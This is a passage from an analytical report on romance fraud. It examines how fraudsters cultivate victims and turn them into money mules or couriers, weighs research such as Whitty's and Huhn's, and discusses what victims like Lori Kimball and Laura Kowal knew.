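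Espinoza was writing before the trial and relied on official records, news reports and earlier research, so the paper offers an analogy rather than a measurement. The Ohio case fits it fairly well, since Hall could have told the police little beyond what the app had shown her, and the callers were still free almost two years later. But plenty of frauds without a courier go unsolved too. The analogy also leaves out that a courier, unlike a bank transfer, can ask questions, back out, call the police or be hurt. Espinoza describes couriers like Hall as victims of a kind of forced criminality, which seems wrong in her case, because nobody forced her to take the job, and it came through an app she had used for years.

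### Students sent by fake police

Threats can also turn a victim into a courier. Police in Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia have warned about callers who pose as Chinese officials, accuse Chinese students of crimes and demand money to clear their names. The callers then tell some students to help the "investigation" by visiting other victims to collect money or deliver forged documents. These students have usually paid already and may see cooperation as the only way out.

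Espinoza compares obedience to fake officers with Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which many volunteers gave another person what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because the experimenter told them to. The comparison only partly fits, because Milgram's volunteers believed they were hurting someone, while a student who believes the callers thinks the visit is legitimate police work.

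### Arson in Russia

People have attacked military recruitment offices in Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some of them in protest at the war. Others, many of them elderly, told police that someone on the phone had talked them into it. Such attacks clustered in the summer of 2023 and again in December 2024, when the targets included banks and cash machines. In a typical account, callers posing as bank staff or security officers first took the person's savings, then said that starting a fire would help catch the thieves or get the money back.

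Russian officials say that the callers operate from Ukraine and that its intelligence services are behind many of the attacks. Because Russia is at war with Ukraine, this claim needs independent support. Arson convictions don't provide it, since witnesses and cameras can show who lit a fire but not who was on the phone. The arsonists' own accounts need some caution, because anyone facing a long sentence has a reason to blame a caller. Still, so many people in different cities have told similar stories that they are unlikely to have all made them up.

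Unlike the couriers, who were mistaken about what was in the bag, the arsonists in the Russian cases knew they were starting a fire but had a false belief about why it was justified. Because they knew what they were doing, these cases are the most extreme of the physical errands, even where nobody was hurt.

### Love, money, fear and a paid job

| Person | What they thought the errand was | Main motive | Lost money to fraud first? | Outcome |
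|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposto | Carrying clothes to Melbourne | Love | Yes | Acquitted after a death sentence |
| Nelson | Carrying dress samples to Japan | Love | None reported | Six years |
| Frampton | Carrying a model's suitcase to her | Love | None reported | Four years and eight months |
| Retired pastor | Carrying property deeds to London | Recovering money, and a promise | Yes | Six years after a guilty plea |
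| Seibert | Carrying a present to a banker in Japan | Recovering money | Yes, about $150,000 | Stopped before leaving the US |
| Toland-Hall | Delivering a package | Pay | No | Killed; her killer convicted of murder |

Fraudsters can also get someone to run a dangerous errand without romance. The pastor was in contact with Joy for six years before he travelled, but Hall needed only a request in an app. Collecting a package was her normal work, so the callers did not have to win her trust. Earlier losses can also help the fraudster, because a person who has already paid may go along with a strange request that seems to offer a way to get the money back.

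A fraudster could arrange a drug courier's journey from anywhere, but someone else had to hide the drugs and hand them over. A man brought the pastor his packages in Lima, Nelson collected her samples from an acquaintance in Laos, and Exposto got her backpack from a man in China. The Ohio callers managed without an accomplice at the house, but they would still have needed someone to receive the $12,000 at the other end.

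## How affection is turned into compliance

Fraudsters usually build a victim's trust first, then rely on it when they ask the victim to launder money. This period of trust-building, called cultivation, may last a few weeks or several years. Research on cultivation has focused mostly on why victims send their own money, and much less on why some go on to handle money stolen from other people.

### Cultivation follows a plan

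Investigators who entered a Cambodian scam compound found thousands of people trained to win the trust of Americans. The compound had a whiteboard with instructions for finding victims and a day-by-day plan for manipulating them, an FBI agent told the Baltimore television station WMAR in 2026.

*Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) examines the psychology of romance-baiting, partly through 26 of the manuals that fraudsters work from. Its table *Supplementary Material C. Scam Manuals & Theories* links all 26 to social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by telling each other steadily more private things. It links 23 to attachment theory, which concerns the bonds people form with those who make them feel secure. The researchers made these links themselves, so the manuals' writers may never have read any psychology. But written instructions for becoming intimate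 with a stranger are good evidence that fraudsters build the intimacy deliberately.

This evidence comes from romance-baiting, which large organisations often run. Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026), in *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, reached a similar conclusion about Ghana, where offenders mostly work in looser groups. They concluded from court files and interviews with active and former offenders that romance fraud takes planning and sustained deception and is not opportunistic.

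### Whitty's seven stages

The most widely used account of how the fraud unfolds comes from Monica Whitty, the psychologist who later studied the drug courier's chat logs. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people, all but one of them in Britain, usually for three to five hours. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000, and four had believed in a false lover without losing any. Whitty arranged their experiences into seven stages:

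1. The victim goes online hoping to find an ideal partner.
2. The fraudster presents a profile that fits this hope. The men in these profiles were often widowed professionals or army officers with a child. The women were often students or had low-paid jobs such as nursing.
3. Cultivation begins, which Whitty calls grooming. The two exchange messages every morning and evening, and the victim confides things that he or she may never have told anyone. Towards the end, the fraudster may ask for a gift to see whether the victim will agree.
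4. The fraudster asks for money. Most began with a small sum and then asked for more, but others invented an emergency. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had known her suitor for about a month, and he had asked her for nothing, when he sent a message reading "Pleeeeease Help". She parted with over £90,000 in a weekend. If a victim refuses, the fraudster returns to cultivation and tries again later.
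5. The requests continue, either as new emergencies or as a stream of small sums. A fraudster may also ask for too much and then settle for less. One man was unable to find £2,000 for an air fare, so he sent half.
6. In a few cases, once the victim had no money left, the fraudster persuaded him or her to perform sexual acts on a webcam. Some fraudsters later used a recording for blackmail.
7. The victim returns to the fraud. Most of those who learned the truth from the police went back to the same fraudster or fell for a new one. Some fraudsters admitted the deception but said they had since fallen in love.

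Few people go through every stage. Most of those who returned to the fraud, for example, had skipped the webcam.

The best evidence that cultivation matters comes from a man who was in touch with two fraudsters. One, who claimed to be on a business trip to Nigeria, asked for money after two weeks, and the man broke off contact. The other, who claimed to live in Romania, waited more than a year before asking, and the man still thought that relationship was genuine when Whitty interviewed him. The longer wait may explain the difference, since his character was the same in both cases, but a request from Nigeria may also have looked more like the frauds he had heard about.

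Communicating in writing also helps the fraudster. Whitty drew on Joseph Walther's theory that online relationships can become "hyperpersonal", meaning closer than they would be face to face, because each person sees only what the other chooses to show and imagines the rest. Her interviewees also kept the messages and reread them continually. One interviewee, Judy, received an email every morning and chatted for about two hours every night. She said she felt "completely addicted".

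These victims still checked facts when they were in love. They asked for boarding passes and for news from the country where the lover claimed to be. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, so the fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to his story. Whitty attributes the woman's acceptance of this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People often relieve it by explaining one belief away.

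The habit of explaining away oddities, which a victim develops over months of smaller ones, is probably even more useful to a fraudster who needs a mule. Someone who only sends money sees the lover's excuses, but a mule also sees deposits from strangers and hears questions from the bank.

### From paying to taking part

Whitty's model has no stage in which the victim helps to defraud somebody else. In the closest example from her interviews, several women thought they were going to marry an American soldier in Iraq, who asked them to look after his bags until he retired. A "diplomat" then demanded fees for delivering the bags and later said customs had found money and gold in them.

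Some of the women flew to Ghana to sign for the money. Men with guns held them in an isolated room for a couple of days, showed them some of the money, gave them a document to sign and let them go. The women went home still believing the story and kept paying until the police told them the truth. They had agreed to accept a stranger's property, sign papers and travel abroad, much as reshippers and drug couriers do, but these fraudsters wanted only the women's own money.

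Abubakari and colleagues cite a seven-stage offender script from earlier research in Ghana: creating a profile, finding out about the target, building trust, carrying out the fraud, "truth reinvention", co-opting victims and abandoning them. In this script, the fraudster co-opts victims only after taking their money. Denise bought gift cards before she gave her suitor access to her bank account, which fits this order, but not every case does. Donna Nelson carried a suitcase to Japan without any reported loss beforehand.

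### Limits of the model

In *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (2023), Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed 26 studies from 2000 to 2021 and found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework. They objected that its stages closely resemble advance-fee fraud, in which people pay small sums in the hope of a much larger benefit, and that Whitty had overlooked earlier work on that fraud, much of it by West African scholars. The complaint about credit has no bearing on whether the stages are right, but Lazarus and colleagues also argued that she could have learned more from that work about fraudsters' motives and how fraudsters come to see their victims as less than human.

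They also thought the model focused too much on individual psychology. Because it relies on what victims remember, it can describe a fraudster's techniques but not the social conditions that lead people into fraud. It also tends to imply that some groups are especially at risk, whereas anyone's vulnerability can change, for instance after a bereavement.

The model's popularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitty was an author of nine of the 26 studies, and two of those used the same interviews. Apart from research in Malaysia, all the studies of victims used data from richer, mostly Western countries. People who describe a fraud after they know how it ended may also remember chance events as parts of a plan. Messages written at the time avoid this problem.

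### Huhn's study of 134,000 messages

In *Laundering Love*, his 2023 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Christopher Huhn used messages of this kind to study how romance-fraud victims become mules and why most of them don't. He analysed more than 134,000 messages between three offenders and 22 victims. Three of the victims had knowingly helped to launder money, and they accounted for 87% of the messages. Huhn also interviewed three other victims in person, none of whom had been a mule.

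Huhn's main finding is that from the beginning, the offender repeats the claims that later requests will depend on, so the victim has heard them many times before a request comes. Some of these claims are about love and commitment, and others are about money, such as a large inheritance. The offender who promised a woman that the funds were "legit money" also told her, in the same message, that this was their chance to be together and that he would never hurt her.

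Introducing the cover story early would help the fraudster. To accept the payment, Ruth, the invented mule who received $40,000 from a building firm, has to believe that her fiancé is an engineer, that a client owes him a fee, that he can't use his own bank account and that they will marry. She would have to assess all four claims at once if he first made them on the day the money arrived. Mentioning them every week for six months beforehand leaves only the deposit as something new.

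Huhn explains the technique by the repetition-induced truth effect, citing a review by the psychologists Christian Unkelbach and Alex Koch. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements, often obscure trivia. Later they tend to rate statements they have seen before, including false ones, as truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This often works, because people generally hear true claims more often than any particular false one.

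Huhn redefines grooming as the strategic use of this effect, which is narrower than Whitty's meaning. His full theory has three elements: a romantically lonely victim, persistent contact and an offender who repeats the right premises. Together they can lead the victim to grant exploitative requests and eventually to decide to take part in a crime.

The experiments support only part of this theory. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, but usually only modestly, and participants risk nothing by believing a piece of trivia. A mule has to act on the belief, often after a bank has raised doubts. But a victim may read the same claim hundreds of times, and more if she rereads old messages as Whitty's interviewees did.

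### Whether repetition caused the compliance

The three mules had far more contact with the offenders than the other victims did. If we take the total as exactly 134,000 messages, the averages are:

mules: 134,000 × 0.87 ÷ 3 ≈ 38,900 messages each

other victims: 134,000 × 0.13 ÷ 19 ≈ 900 messages each

So each mule exchanged about 40 times as many messages as each of the others. This could be because repetition produces compliance, but compliance could also lead to more messages. To launder money through someone, the offender has to announce deposits, send account details and check that the money has left. He also has good reason to spend more time on someone who does what he asks than on someone who refuses.

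Loneliness may also make a person both write more and be more willing to take risks to keep a relationship. Huhn's theory includes loneliness, but if loneliness drives both, the message count can't show how much repetition adds to its effect.

A better test would count only the messages sent before the first request to move money. It would measure how often the offender repeated the relevant claims per hundred messages, because longer conversations contain more repetition. It would also compare the mules with people who refused the same request after a similar amount of contact. Even a careful comparison could easily be misleading with only three mules.

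Huhn's three mules knew they were helping with a crime, but he argues that a person can know this and still believe in the lover. Offenders repeat both that they love the victim and that the money is legitimate, so if repetition makes people believe, it is unclear why it would work for the first claim and fail for the second. Perhaps the mules saw evidence against the story about the money, such as complaints from banks, but nothing as clear against the love. In that case, the effect of repetition depends heavily on what else the victim learns.

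A long relationship does not always strengthen belief. Fortune (2026) reports that victims often work out that the lover is lying long before they break off contact. A single event can also change someone's mind. Ann, one of Whitty's interviewees, started sending money after her suitor sent her a huge box of flowers, two boxes of chocolates and a teddy bear. The delivery also convinced a doubtful friend.

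Repetition is therefore plausibly part of how offenders cultivate victims. The messages are good evidence that offenders use repetition, but much weaker evidence that it turns victims into mules.

### Growing requests and sunk costs

People who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser sent someone to ask Californian householders to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign outside their homes. About one in six agreed when this was the first request, compared with about three quarters of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. The usual explanation is that people want to act consistently.

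James Barnacle, the head of the FBI's financial crimes section, described an "expansion of the ask" in CBS News' *Romance scammers turn victims into "money mules," creating a legal minefield*. As a romance-fraud victim gives money, the requests continue and increasingly include moving money for the fraudster.

In the same report, Jennifer Gosha, a postal worker near Chicago, described how this can feel. A man she was dating, who told her he was a doctor, first asked her to run errands such as collecting his dry cleaning or picking up an order from Macy's. His requests became more involved over time. Prosecutors accused her of helping him and another man set up bank accounts and move money. She had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial, so she had a reason to describe her involvement as gradual. Unlike most victims of online romance fraud, she had also met the man in person.

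Sunk costs keep a victim going because stopping would mean accepting that everything so far was wasted. Nicci MacLeod, a linguist at Aston University, said in AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility* that fraudsters exploit the idea of "one final payment" before happiness. Whitty found that romance-fraud victims were usually trying to save the relationship rather than the money. She also compared their experience to a near-win on a slot machine. A victim might buy the lover a plane ticket, then hear about an accident on the way to the airport and feel that the two had almost met.

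Like the retired pastor and Daniel Seibert, a victim who has sent money may see a new request as a way to get it back. A request to receive money can seem to offer that chance because it suggests that the lover, who has always needed money, will soon have some.

### Affection as a reason to offend

Repetition and growing requests could explain why someone fails to notice a crime, but are less helpful for explaining why someone would knowingly commit one. To explain that, Huhn drew on a 2015 study by Clinton Free and Pamela Murphy of people who commit fraud together. They interviewed 37 people convicted of offences such as insider trading and money laundering, and found that "affective bonds", or emotional ties between offenders, were one reason for taking part. Close relationships could justify a crime even to people not generally inclined to break the law.

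Huhn suggests that a lonely victim may likewise prefer breaking the law to going back to life without the relationship.

The comparison with Free and Murphy's offenders is imperfect, because in romance fraud only the mule feels the bond. Even if she knows she is committing a crime, she is deceived about who her partner is. But her attachment to an imaginary partner can still motivate her, so these differences affect how much we should blame her more than whether the attachment explains her actions.

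### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolation, humiliation and threats, that one partner uses to dominate the other. In *Understanding Romance Fraud*, Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards (2018) interviewed 21 Australian victims and argued that fraudsters used non-violent abuse to make victims meet continuing demands for money. According to the review by Lazarus and colleagues, the study found eight of the nine kinds of psychological abuse in a standard classification from domestic violence research, including isolating victims, degrading them and making affection conditional on obedience.

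Denise's suitor started fights when she questioned him. A fraudster broke up with Pam, another of Whitty's interviewees, and she sent the money he wanted after they made up. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 papers, reports that many victims came to see the early move from a dating site to private messages as a way to isolate them and avoid detection.

A fraudster overseas can't physically confine or hit the victim, and she can in principle end the relationship by turning off her phone. Control therefore probably depends more on her wish to keep the relationship than it would in person, at least until the fraudster has something else to threaten her with. Cross and colleagues studied demands for money, so their interviews don't directly show that the same tactics turn victims into mules.

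### Requests that don't look like requests

In *The Language of Romance Crimes*, Elisabeth Carter (2024) analysed 71 extracts from 30 cases to examine how fraudsters avoid causing alarm. She divided the course of the fraud into romance, transition, finance and open threats. In the transition, the fraudster introduces money into the romance, and may present a payment as a short-term loan, an investment or a joint enterprise. Some victims feel compelled to offer money and believe it was their own idea.

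This may help explain why public warnings fail. They commonly tell people to beware of sudden demands from strangers, but the victim doesn't regard the lover as a stranger, and the demand doesn't seem sudden. A request to receive money is even easier to disguise. If a fraudster says that investors need an American account to pay into, the victim may see this as an invitation to join a business rather than a request for a favour.

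Carter chose the extracts as representative moments, so they show how fraudsters word their requests but not how often each wording works. To find that out, she would have needed to compare them with requests that victims refused.

### Telling the explanations apart

A fraudster can use all these methods on the same person, so evidence for one is not evidence against the rest. But each method should produce a different pattern of messages, which researchers could test for in complete sets of messages.

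| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Among victims who are equally attached, a request works better if they have often heard the claims behind it | Ann, who began paying after one delivery of gifts |
| Growing requests | People who have done small favours agree more often than people who have done none | Fiona, who sent over £90,000 at the first request |
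| Sunk costs | The more a victim has already lost, the more likely she is to agree | Nelson, who had no reported losses before her trip |
| Affective bonds | Some victims help even though they know it is a crime | The retired pastor, who travelled after marrying someone else |
| Coercive control | Victims keep complying after love has given way to fear | The New Jersey mail carrier, who reported no threats |
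| Disguised requests | Victims often can't say when anyone asked them for anything | Laura Kowal, who received direct instructions |

For an unwitting mule, a familiar story and a well-disguised request may be enough. If she believes the money belongs to her partner, helping to move it seems normal. A mule who knows about the crime needs a stronger motive, such as love, fear or the hope of recovering her losses.

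### From affection to threat

In the first months of her relationship with "Frank Borg", Laura Kowal received love notes and spent hours on giddy phone calls with him. By the second year, according to CBS News, he was telling her how to set up fake companies and bank accounts to move money. She also lost $1.5 million to the fraud.

Once a victim has moved stolen money, the fraudster can use that against her. Barnacle told CBS News that fraudsters use a victim's crime as a "hook". A victim who leaves before she moves any stolen money loses the relationship and whatever she has paid. Afterwards, she may also fear arrest, because the fraudster has messages in which she agreed to help and the account is in her name.

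The threat can work even if she has committed no crime. An unwitting mule may have a good defence, but she probably doesn't know that, and to find out she would have to tell a lawyer or the police what she has done. The fraudster has little reason to carry out the threat, since he would lose a working mule, but she can't be sure he won't.

Obeying also makes her legal position worse. If the fraudster tells her that the money was stolen, she makes any further transfers knowingly, and a threat that was exaggerated at first becomes more accurate with each one.

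Carter found that some fraudsters collect messages and intimate pictures during the romance and use them for blackmail when it stops producing money. A fraudster could use a picture to force a victim into her first illegal transfer. He can use the transfer itself as leverage only after she has made it, so that leverage explains why mules continue but not why they start.

It is unclear how often fraudsters make such threats. Barnacle gave no figures, and Huhn theorizes that his three mules took part because of repeated claims, loneliness and attachment rather than threats. A fraudster has a reason to save threats for a mule who is already trying to leave, because it is hard to keep pretending to love someone while blackmailing her.

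Kowal's daughter, Kelly Gowe, believes that her mother realised she was being defrauded and tried to get out, and that the fraudsters then coerced her into working for them. Gowe found that Kowal had bought a burner phone to communicate with them. Kowal drowned in the Mississippi in 2020, while federal investigators were looking into her companies for possible money laundering, so she never gave her own account.

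## What the victims knew

Officials and reporters often call romance victims who move money "unwitting". There are at least four things that such a victim may not know:

1. The lover is false.
2. The money is stolen.
3. Moving it is a crime.
4. Somebody else is being harmed.

A victim who learns one of these facts has good reason to suspect the others, but she may not suspect them. If the engineer tells Ruth, the hypothetical mule, that he is hiding his fee from the tax authorities, and she helps him, she knows she is breaking the law. But she is still wrong about where the money came from, doesn't know that a building firm has lost $40,000, and expects to marry him.

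### Where the FBI's grades fall short

The FBI's three grades don't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. The table compares IC3's definitions with what Huhn concluded about the three mules whose messages he studied.

| | Unwitting | Witting | Complicit | Huhn's three mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lover is false | Unaware | Not specified | Not specified | Denied it |
| The money is stolen | Unaware | Ignores the signs | Aware | Unclear |
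| Moving it is a crime | Unaware | Ignores the signs | Aware | Aware |
| Somebody else is being harmed | Unaware | Not specified | Not specified | Unclear |

IC3 mentions belief in the romance only in its definition of unwitting mules. It defines its other two categories in terms of the money and the crime, so a mule in either could still believe the romance was real, as the three people in *Laundering Love* did.

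According to CBS News' *Colorado man pursued romance with stolen COVID relief money*, William Chadwick, a 63-year-old from Colorado, used money illegally obtained from federal relief programmes to court a woman he had met online, who turned out to be a fraudster. He pleaded guilty to money laundering, which suggests he knew something was wrong with the money. He may have found it easier to overlook the harm because the money came from the government rather than from a person.

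A U.S. Department of Justice chart also lists a motive for each grade of mule. Unwitting mules trust that the romance or job is real. Witting mules want money or are unwilling to acknowledge their role. Neither description fits someone who admits to herself that the money comes from crime and moves it for love.

Official usage also varies. The FDIC OIG has only two categories, based on how criminals recruited the mule. It calls mules witting if they were recruited intentionally and unwitting if they were recruited through deception. A romance victim who later guesses the truth and carries on would be unwitting under this definition but witting under the FBI's. Huhn calls his three mules "witting", but the FBI would call them complicit because they knew they were committing a crime.

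### Lori Kimball's warnings

Lori Kimball, a widow from Castle Rock, Colorado, moved stolen money for almost two years after a police officer told her she was committing a crime. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Plea Agreement and Statement of Facts Relevant to Sentencing* (2025), which she signed when she pleaded guilty, describes what happened.

Kimball met "Joe Hart" on a dating app in early 2022. He said he was living on an offshore oil rig. That autumn she sent him large amounts of her own money. In December he began asking her to receive money from other people, turn it into bitcoin and send it on. She heard many warnings:

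| When | Who warned her | What they told her | Stolen money she moved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after she met Hart | Friends | He was lying or wasn't a real person | All of it |
| January 2023 | A police officer | She was committing crimes for him | $3.49 million |
| About September 2023 | A victim, J.L., by letter | She was taking part in a romance scam | $2.46 million |
| December 2023 | The exchange crypto.com and Thread Bank | She had to explain her transactions | At least $1.35 million |
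| September 2024 | FirsTier Bank | It was closing her account because of large unexplained sums | At least $244,000 |

Together, these people gave Kimball reason to doubt everything Hart had told her. The letter is the most important evidence about harm because it came from a woman who had sent Kimball money and then realised she was a victim. Kimball wrote back, then moved another $2.46 million, about 70% of the total.

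Kimball may not have believed what people told her, but she denied having actual knowledge of the fraud. Both sides agreed that Hart kept giving her false explanations when she asked about the money, which he would have had little reason to do if she had already known the truth. She also received no fee, although she used some of the money for mortgage payments, small purchases and gifts to relatives.

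Her lies to the companies are harder to explain. She told crypto.com that she was mining bitcoin with investors' money. She told Thread Bank that two of the victims were investors in a startup, and that part of their money would pay for a life insurance website. She must have known these stories were false, so she presumably realised the truth would not satisfy the companies. But someone who trusted her partner and thought banks were being obstructive could have told the same lies. The lies are good evidence that she knew she had something to hide, but weaker evidence that she knew Hart was an invention.

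In the end, Kimball agreed that she "knew or was deliberately ignorant" that the money came from unlawful activity. Deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. Both sides could sign because the "or" meant Kimball could go on denying actual knowledge, while prosecutors could still argue at sentencing that she had it.

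The agreement therefore leaves open what she believed about Hart. Peter McNeilly, the US attorney, went further when a judge sentenced her to a year and a day in prison. He said that she had been a victim but "then joined those who targeted her" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, *Castle Rock Woman Sentenced For Defrauding Victims In Romance Scams*). That wording suggests she knew they had targeted her, which she had not admitted.

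### Laura Kowal's emails and note

Laura Kowal's trust in "Frank Borg" weakened within months. CBS News' *When her mother went missing* reports that she told him she loved him 12 days after his first email in October 2018, and wrote that she was trusting him "blindly". By May 2019 she was "struggling", and she complained that he and "these strangers" were finding out more about her than she knew about him.

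Besides the companies and bank accounts, Borg told her to mortgage her home and make fake dating profiles on Match.com and Christian Mingle.

Of Kowal's tasks, making the fake dating profiles is the hardest to explain if she didn't know about the fraud, because such profiles have no obvious innocent use, while a new company might belong to a real business. She had met Borg on Match.com, so she had reason to wonder whether his profile was false and who would answer the ones she made. He may have given her an explanation, as Hart did for Kimball. CBS News doesn't say whether she made the profiles before or after she expressed her doubts.

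While Kowal was missing, her daughter, Kelly Gowe, found an undated note in a filing cabinet. Kowal had written that she had been living a double life for the past year and had tried to stop "many times", but "knew I would end up dead". If the note is true, she understood enough to want to stop and carried on because she was afraid.

As well as threats, Gowe has suggested that her mother may have been trying to get her money back. If her mother feared for her life, she must have known that she was dealing with dangerous people, but if she hoped to recover her money, she must have thought that they might still pay her.

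The emails don't establish what Kowal knew, because more and more of the conversations took place offline as the fraud went on. Police warnings don't establish it either, since CBS News found no indication that she ever received one. Two days before Kowal's body was found, a federal investigator told her daughter, Gowe, in a voicemail that Kowal might have been a fraud victim. Federal investigators were also treating her as a possible money launderer.

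Kowal seems to have started as an unwitting mule. If the note is accurate, she probably knew by the end that she was helping criminals, which would make her complicit in the FBI's terms. But "complicit" suggests a willing partner, and the FBI's grades are based on what a mule knows. A mule acting under threat may know that she is helping criminals and still want to stop.

Victims can also fall out of love while they continue to move money. Hindustan Times' *Romance Scammers Turned a Texas Man Into an Unwitting Money Mule* (2026) is about a man who laundered cash for an international crime ring after falling for a woman online, and it includes the quotation "It wasn't love toward the end." The remark alone doesn't show what he knew. If he had stopped loving her, he may also have stopped trusting her, which would make "unwitting" a doubtful description of his last transfers, or he may still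 have believed what she said about money.

### Jean Booth and Elizabeth

Jean Booth found strong evidence that her online boyfriend was fake and kept paying him. Linderman (2026) followed her for a year for the Associated Press and drew on more than 10,000 messages for *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*. Booth was 43 and newly divorced when "Donnie", supposedly a paratrooper, contacted her on Match in January 2025.

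The fraudster first asked Booth for money in February. She told him that part of her had known "the whole time", but that a "sliver of hope" remained. He berated her for doubting him. After two days she apologised and sent $7,800.

In April Booth paid for two image-search services and found a photograph of him with a woman at a wedding. The woman's Facebook page had dozens of the pictures he had sent Booth. He said someone was using his photos. A day later he asked for almost $9,000. Booth demanded a timestamped picture, which he didn't provide, and sent the money anyway.

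Booth later joined a support group for victims and reported him to the police. She still sent him $5,000 after he claimed to have lost his passport in Turkey, and another $5,000 in August. In all, she gave him more than $90,000 in 237 days.

Donnie took Booth's own money and didn't ask her to handle anyone else's, so she wasn't a mule. Her case shows only that a victim can have serious doubts and still do what the fraudster wants. Some mules probably do the same, but laundering money also carries a risk of prosecution, which might stop others.

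Booth did meet a mule, though. In April she drove to an address in Frederick, Maryland, where Donnie had once told her to send cash. A woman named Elizabeth answered the door and said that Donnie was the love of her life. For weeks he had been sending her money to deposit in his nanny's account. That day she had received $11,500 that came from Booth.

Elizabeth seems to have been wrong about all four things, and Booth's visit gave her reason to question every one of them in an afternoon. Even so, neither woman blocked Donnie right away. When Elizabeth later stopped answering messages, Booth began to wonder whether Elizabeth had been a victim at all, even though the two had sat on a couch together and compared notes.

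The Associated Press also contacted the woman Booth knew as the nanny. She denied any part in the fraud and said she too had once been in a relationship with Donnie. She may be another victim, but an accomplice could have given the same answer.

### How far to trust a denial

Victims have an obvious reason to say they knew nothing. When the woman near Atlanta reported Yusuf, the police told her she might have committed a crime herself, according to WSB-TV. IC3 warns that mules can face prison, a fine or community service "even if unwitting". That may frighten even an innocent person into leaving out awkward details, such as a conversation with a suspicious bank clerk.

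Some defendants point out that they made no money. Jennifer Gosha asked CBS News why, if she was "complicit", she didn't have even 50 cents. This is some evidence that a mule didn't take part for profit. It is weaker evidence that the mule didn't know about the fraud, because affection may lead a mule to help knowingly, as Huhn thought it did with his three.

Investigators often infer knowledge from ignored warnings. Natalie Reda, a retired postal inspector, told CBS News that she would first tell mules to stop because they were committing a crime, and warn them that they could face charges if inspectors had to come back. Often they carried on. The warning gives confused people a chance to stop, but it also produces evidence against them if they don't.

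A single warning proves only that someone told the victim about the fraud. She has to choose between a stranger's word and that of a man she has talked to every day for months, who can tell her the bank has made a mistake. Several warnings are stronger evidence that she knew, because they usually come from people who don't know one another. To go on believing Hart, Kimball had to think that her friends, a police officer, several companies and another woman were all wrong.

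Memory is a further problem because of hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When asked after the trips to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

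Hindsight might lead a romance victim to remember more suspicion than she felt. *I knew it was a scam* (Cross, 2023) examines what leads victims to recognise romance fraud. A victim who says "I knew it was a scam" may be recalling a real suspicion or reading later knowledge back into the past. Fear of prosecution would instead make victims understate what they knew, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out in any one person.

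Booth's messages show why a record helps. In February she wrote that part of her had known all along. But on the 22nd day of the relationship she had written, "I sometimes wonder, how can this be real?", then asked whether she would wake up and find it was a dream. That could have been suspicion, but it sounds at least as much like happiness.

### Which records are better

Messages that victims wrote during the fraud, without a trial in mind, have helped both defendants and prosecutors. The New Jersey mail carrier's chats persuaded investigators that he was not the thief they had taken him for, while Paul Frampton's texts about sniffer dogs helped to convict him.

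However, messages to the lover can make a victim seem more trusting than she is. After Booth reported Donnie to the police, she kept telling him she loved him and didn't mention the report. Anyone who read only that part of their conversation would have thought she had no doubts. The mules in Huhn's messages may also have kept doubts about the relationship from the men they were writing to.

Investigators and researchers can learn more by comparing those messages with what the victim told and asked other people. A background check or reverse image search shows that she had a question about the lover, and messages to friends may show how she interpreted the answer. A bank's notes can establish what its staff told her and what she replied, as they did with Kimball. Unrecorded phone calls are the biggest gap.

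A victim's failure to look up her lover's photographs is weak evidence that she was avoiding the truth, because it may not have occurred to her to look. A finding of wilful blindness needs some sign that she suspected what a search would show.

### How knowledge changes

Booth's beliefs went back and forth, whereas the FBI describes mules as moving from unwitting to witting. She found the photographs, accepted an explanation and paid. She met Elizabeth, was furious, and within weeks hoped there was an innocent explanation. A mule could waver in the same way, suspecting a crime in March, when her bank closes her account, and believing in the lover again by April.

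Asking what a mule knew at the time of each transfer is therefore more useful than making a single judgment about what she knew overall. Kimball's plea agreement roughly did this by holding her responsible only for money she moved after the police warning. An officer's visit is a convenient dividing line because it has a date, but her beliefs may not have changed that day.

Many romance victims begin helping criminals without understanding what they are doing. Elizabeth, Denise and the mail carrier all seem to have believed they were handling money for somebody they loved. But that description no longer fits Kimball after the first few warnings, and it probably doesn't fit Kowal by the end.

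It is unclear how many victims knew what they were doing, because the known cases are a skewed sample. Prosecutors are more likely to charge people who ignored warnings, so court records contain many of them. Researchers and journalists rely on people who are willing to talk, and those who knew what they were doing have less reason to volunteer, which may be why the Home Office study interviewed only unwitting mules. It is safer to say that victims usually begin by believing in both the lover and his story about the money, and that some carry on after they stop believing in one or the other.

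## How many romance-fraud victims become mules

Nobody has a reliable count of the romance-fraud victims who become mules. The most often repeated figure, up to 30%, comes from a 2019 report by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American non-profit that rates businesses and collects reports of scams. The press coverage that spread the figure doesn't explain how the BBB arrived at it. Romance-fraud complaints and mule accounts are better counted, but those counts don't show how many victims are also mules.

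### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The share of romance-fraud victims who become mules is different from the share of mules who began as romance-fraud victims. The same people are in the numerator each time, but the first share divides them by all victims and the second by all mules. So

share of mules who began as victims = share of victims who became mules × (number of victims ÷ number of mules)

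Suppose a country has 100,000 romance-fraud victims and 10% of them, or 10,000, become mules. If the country has 20,000 mules in all, half began as romance-fraud victims. If it has 200,000, 5% did.

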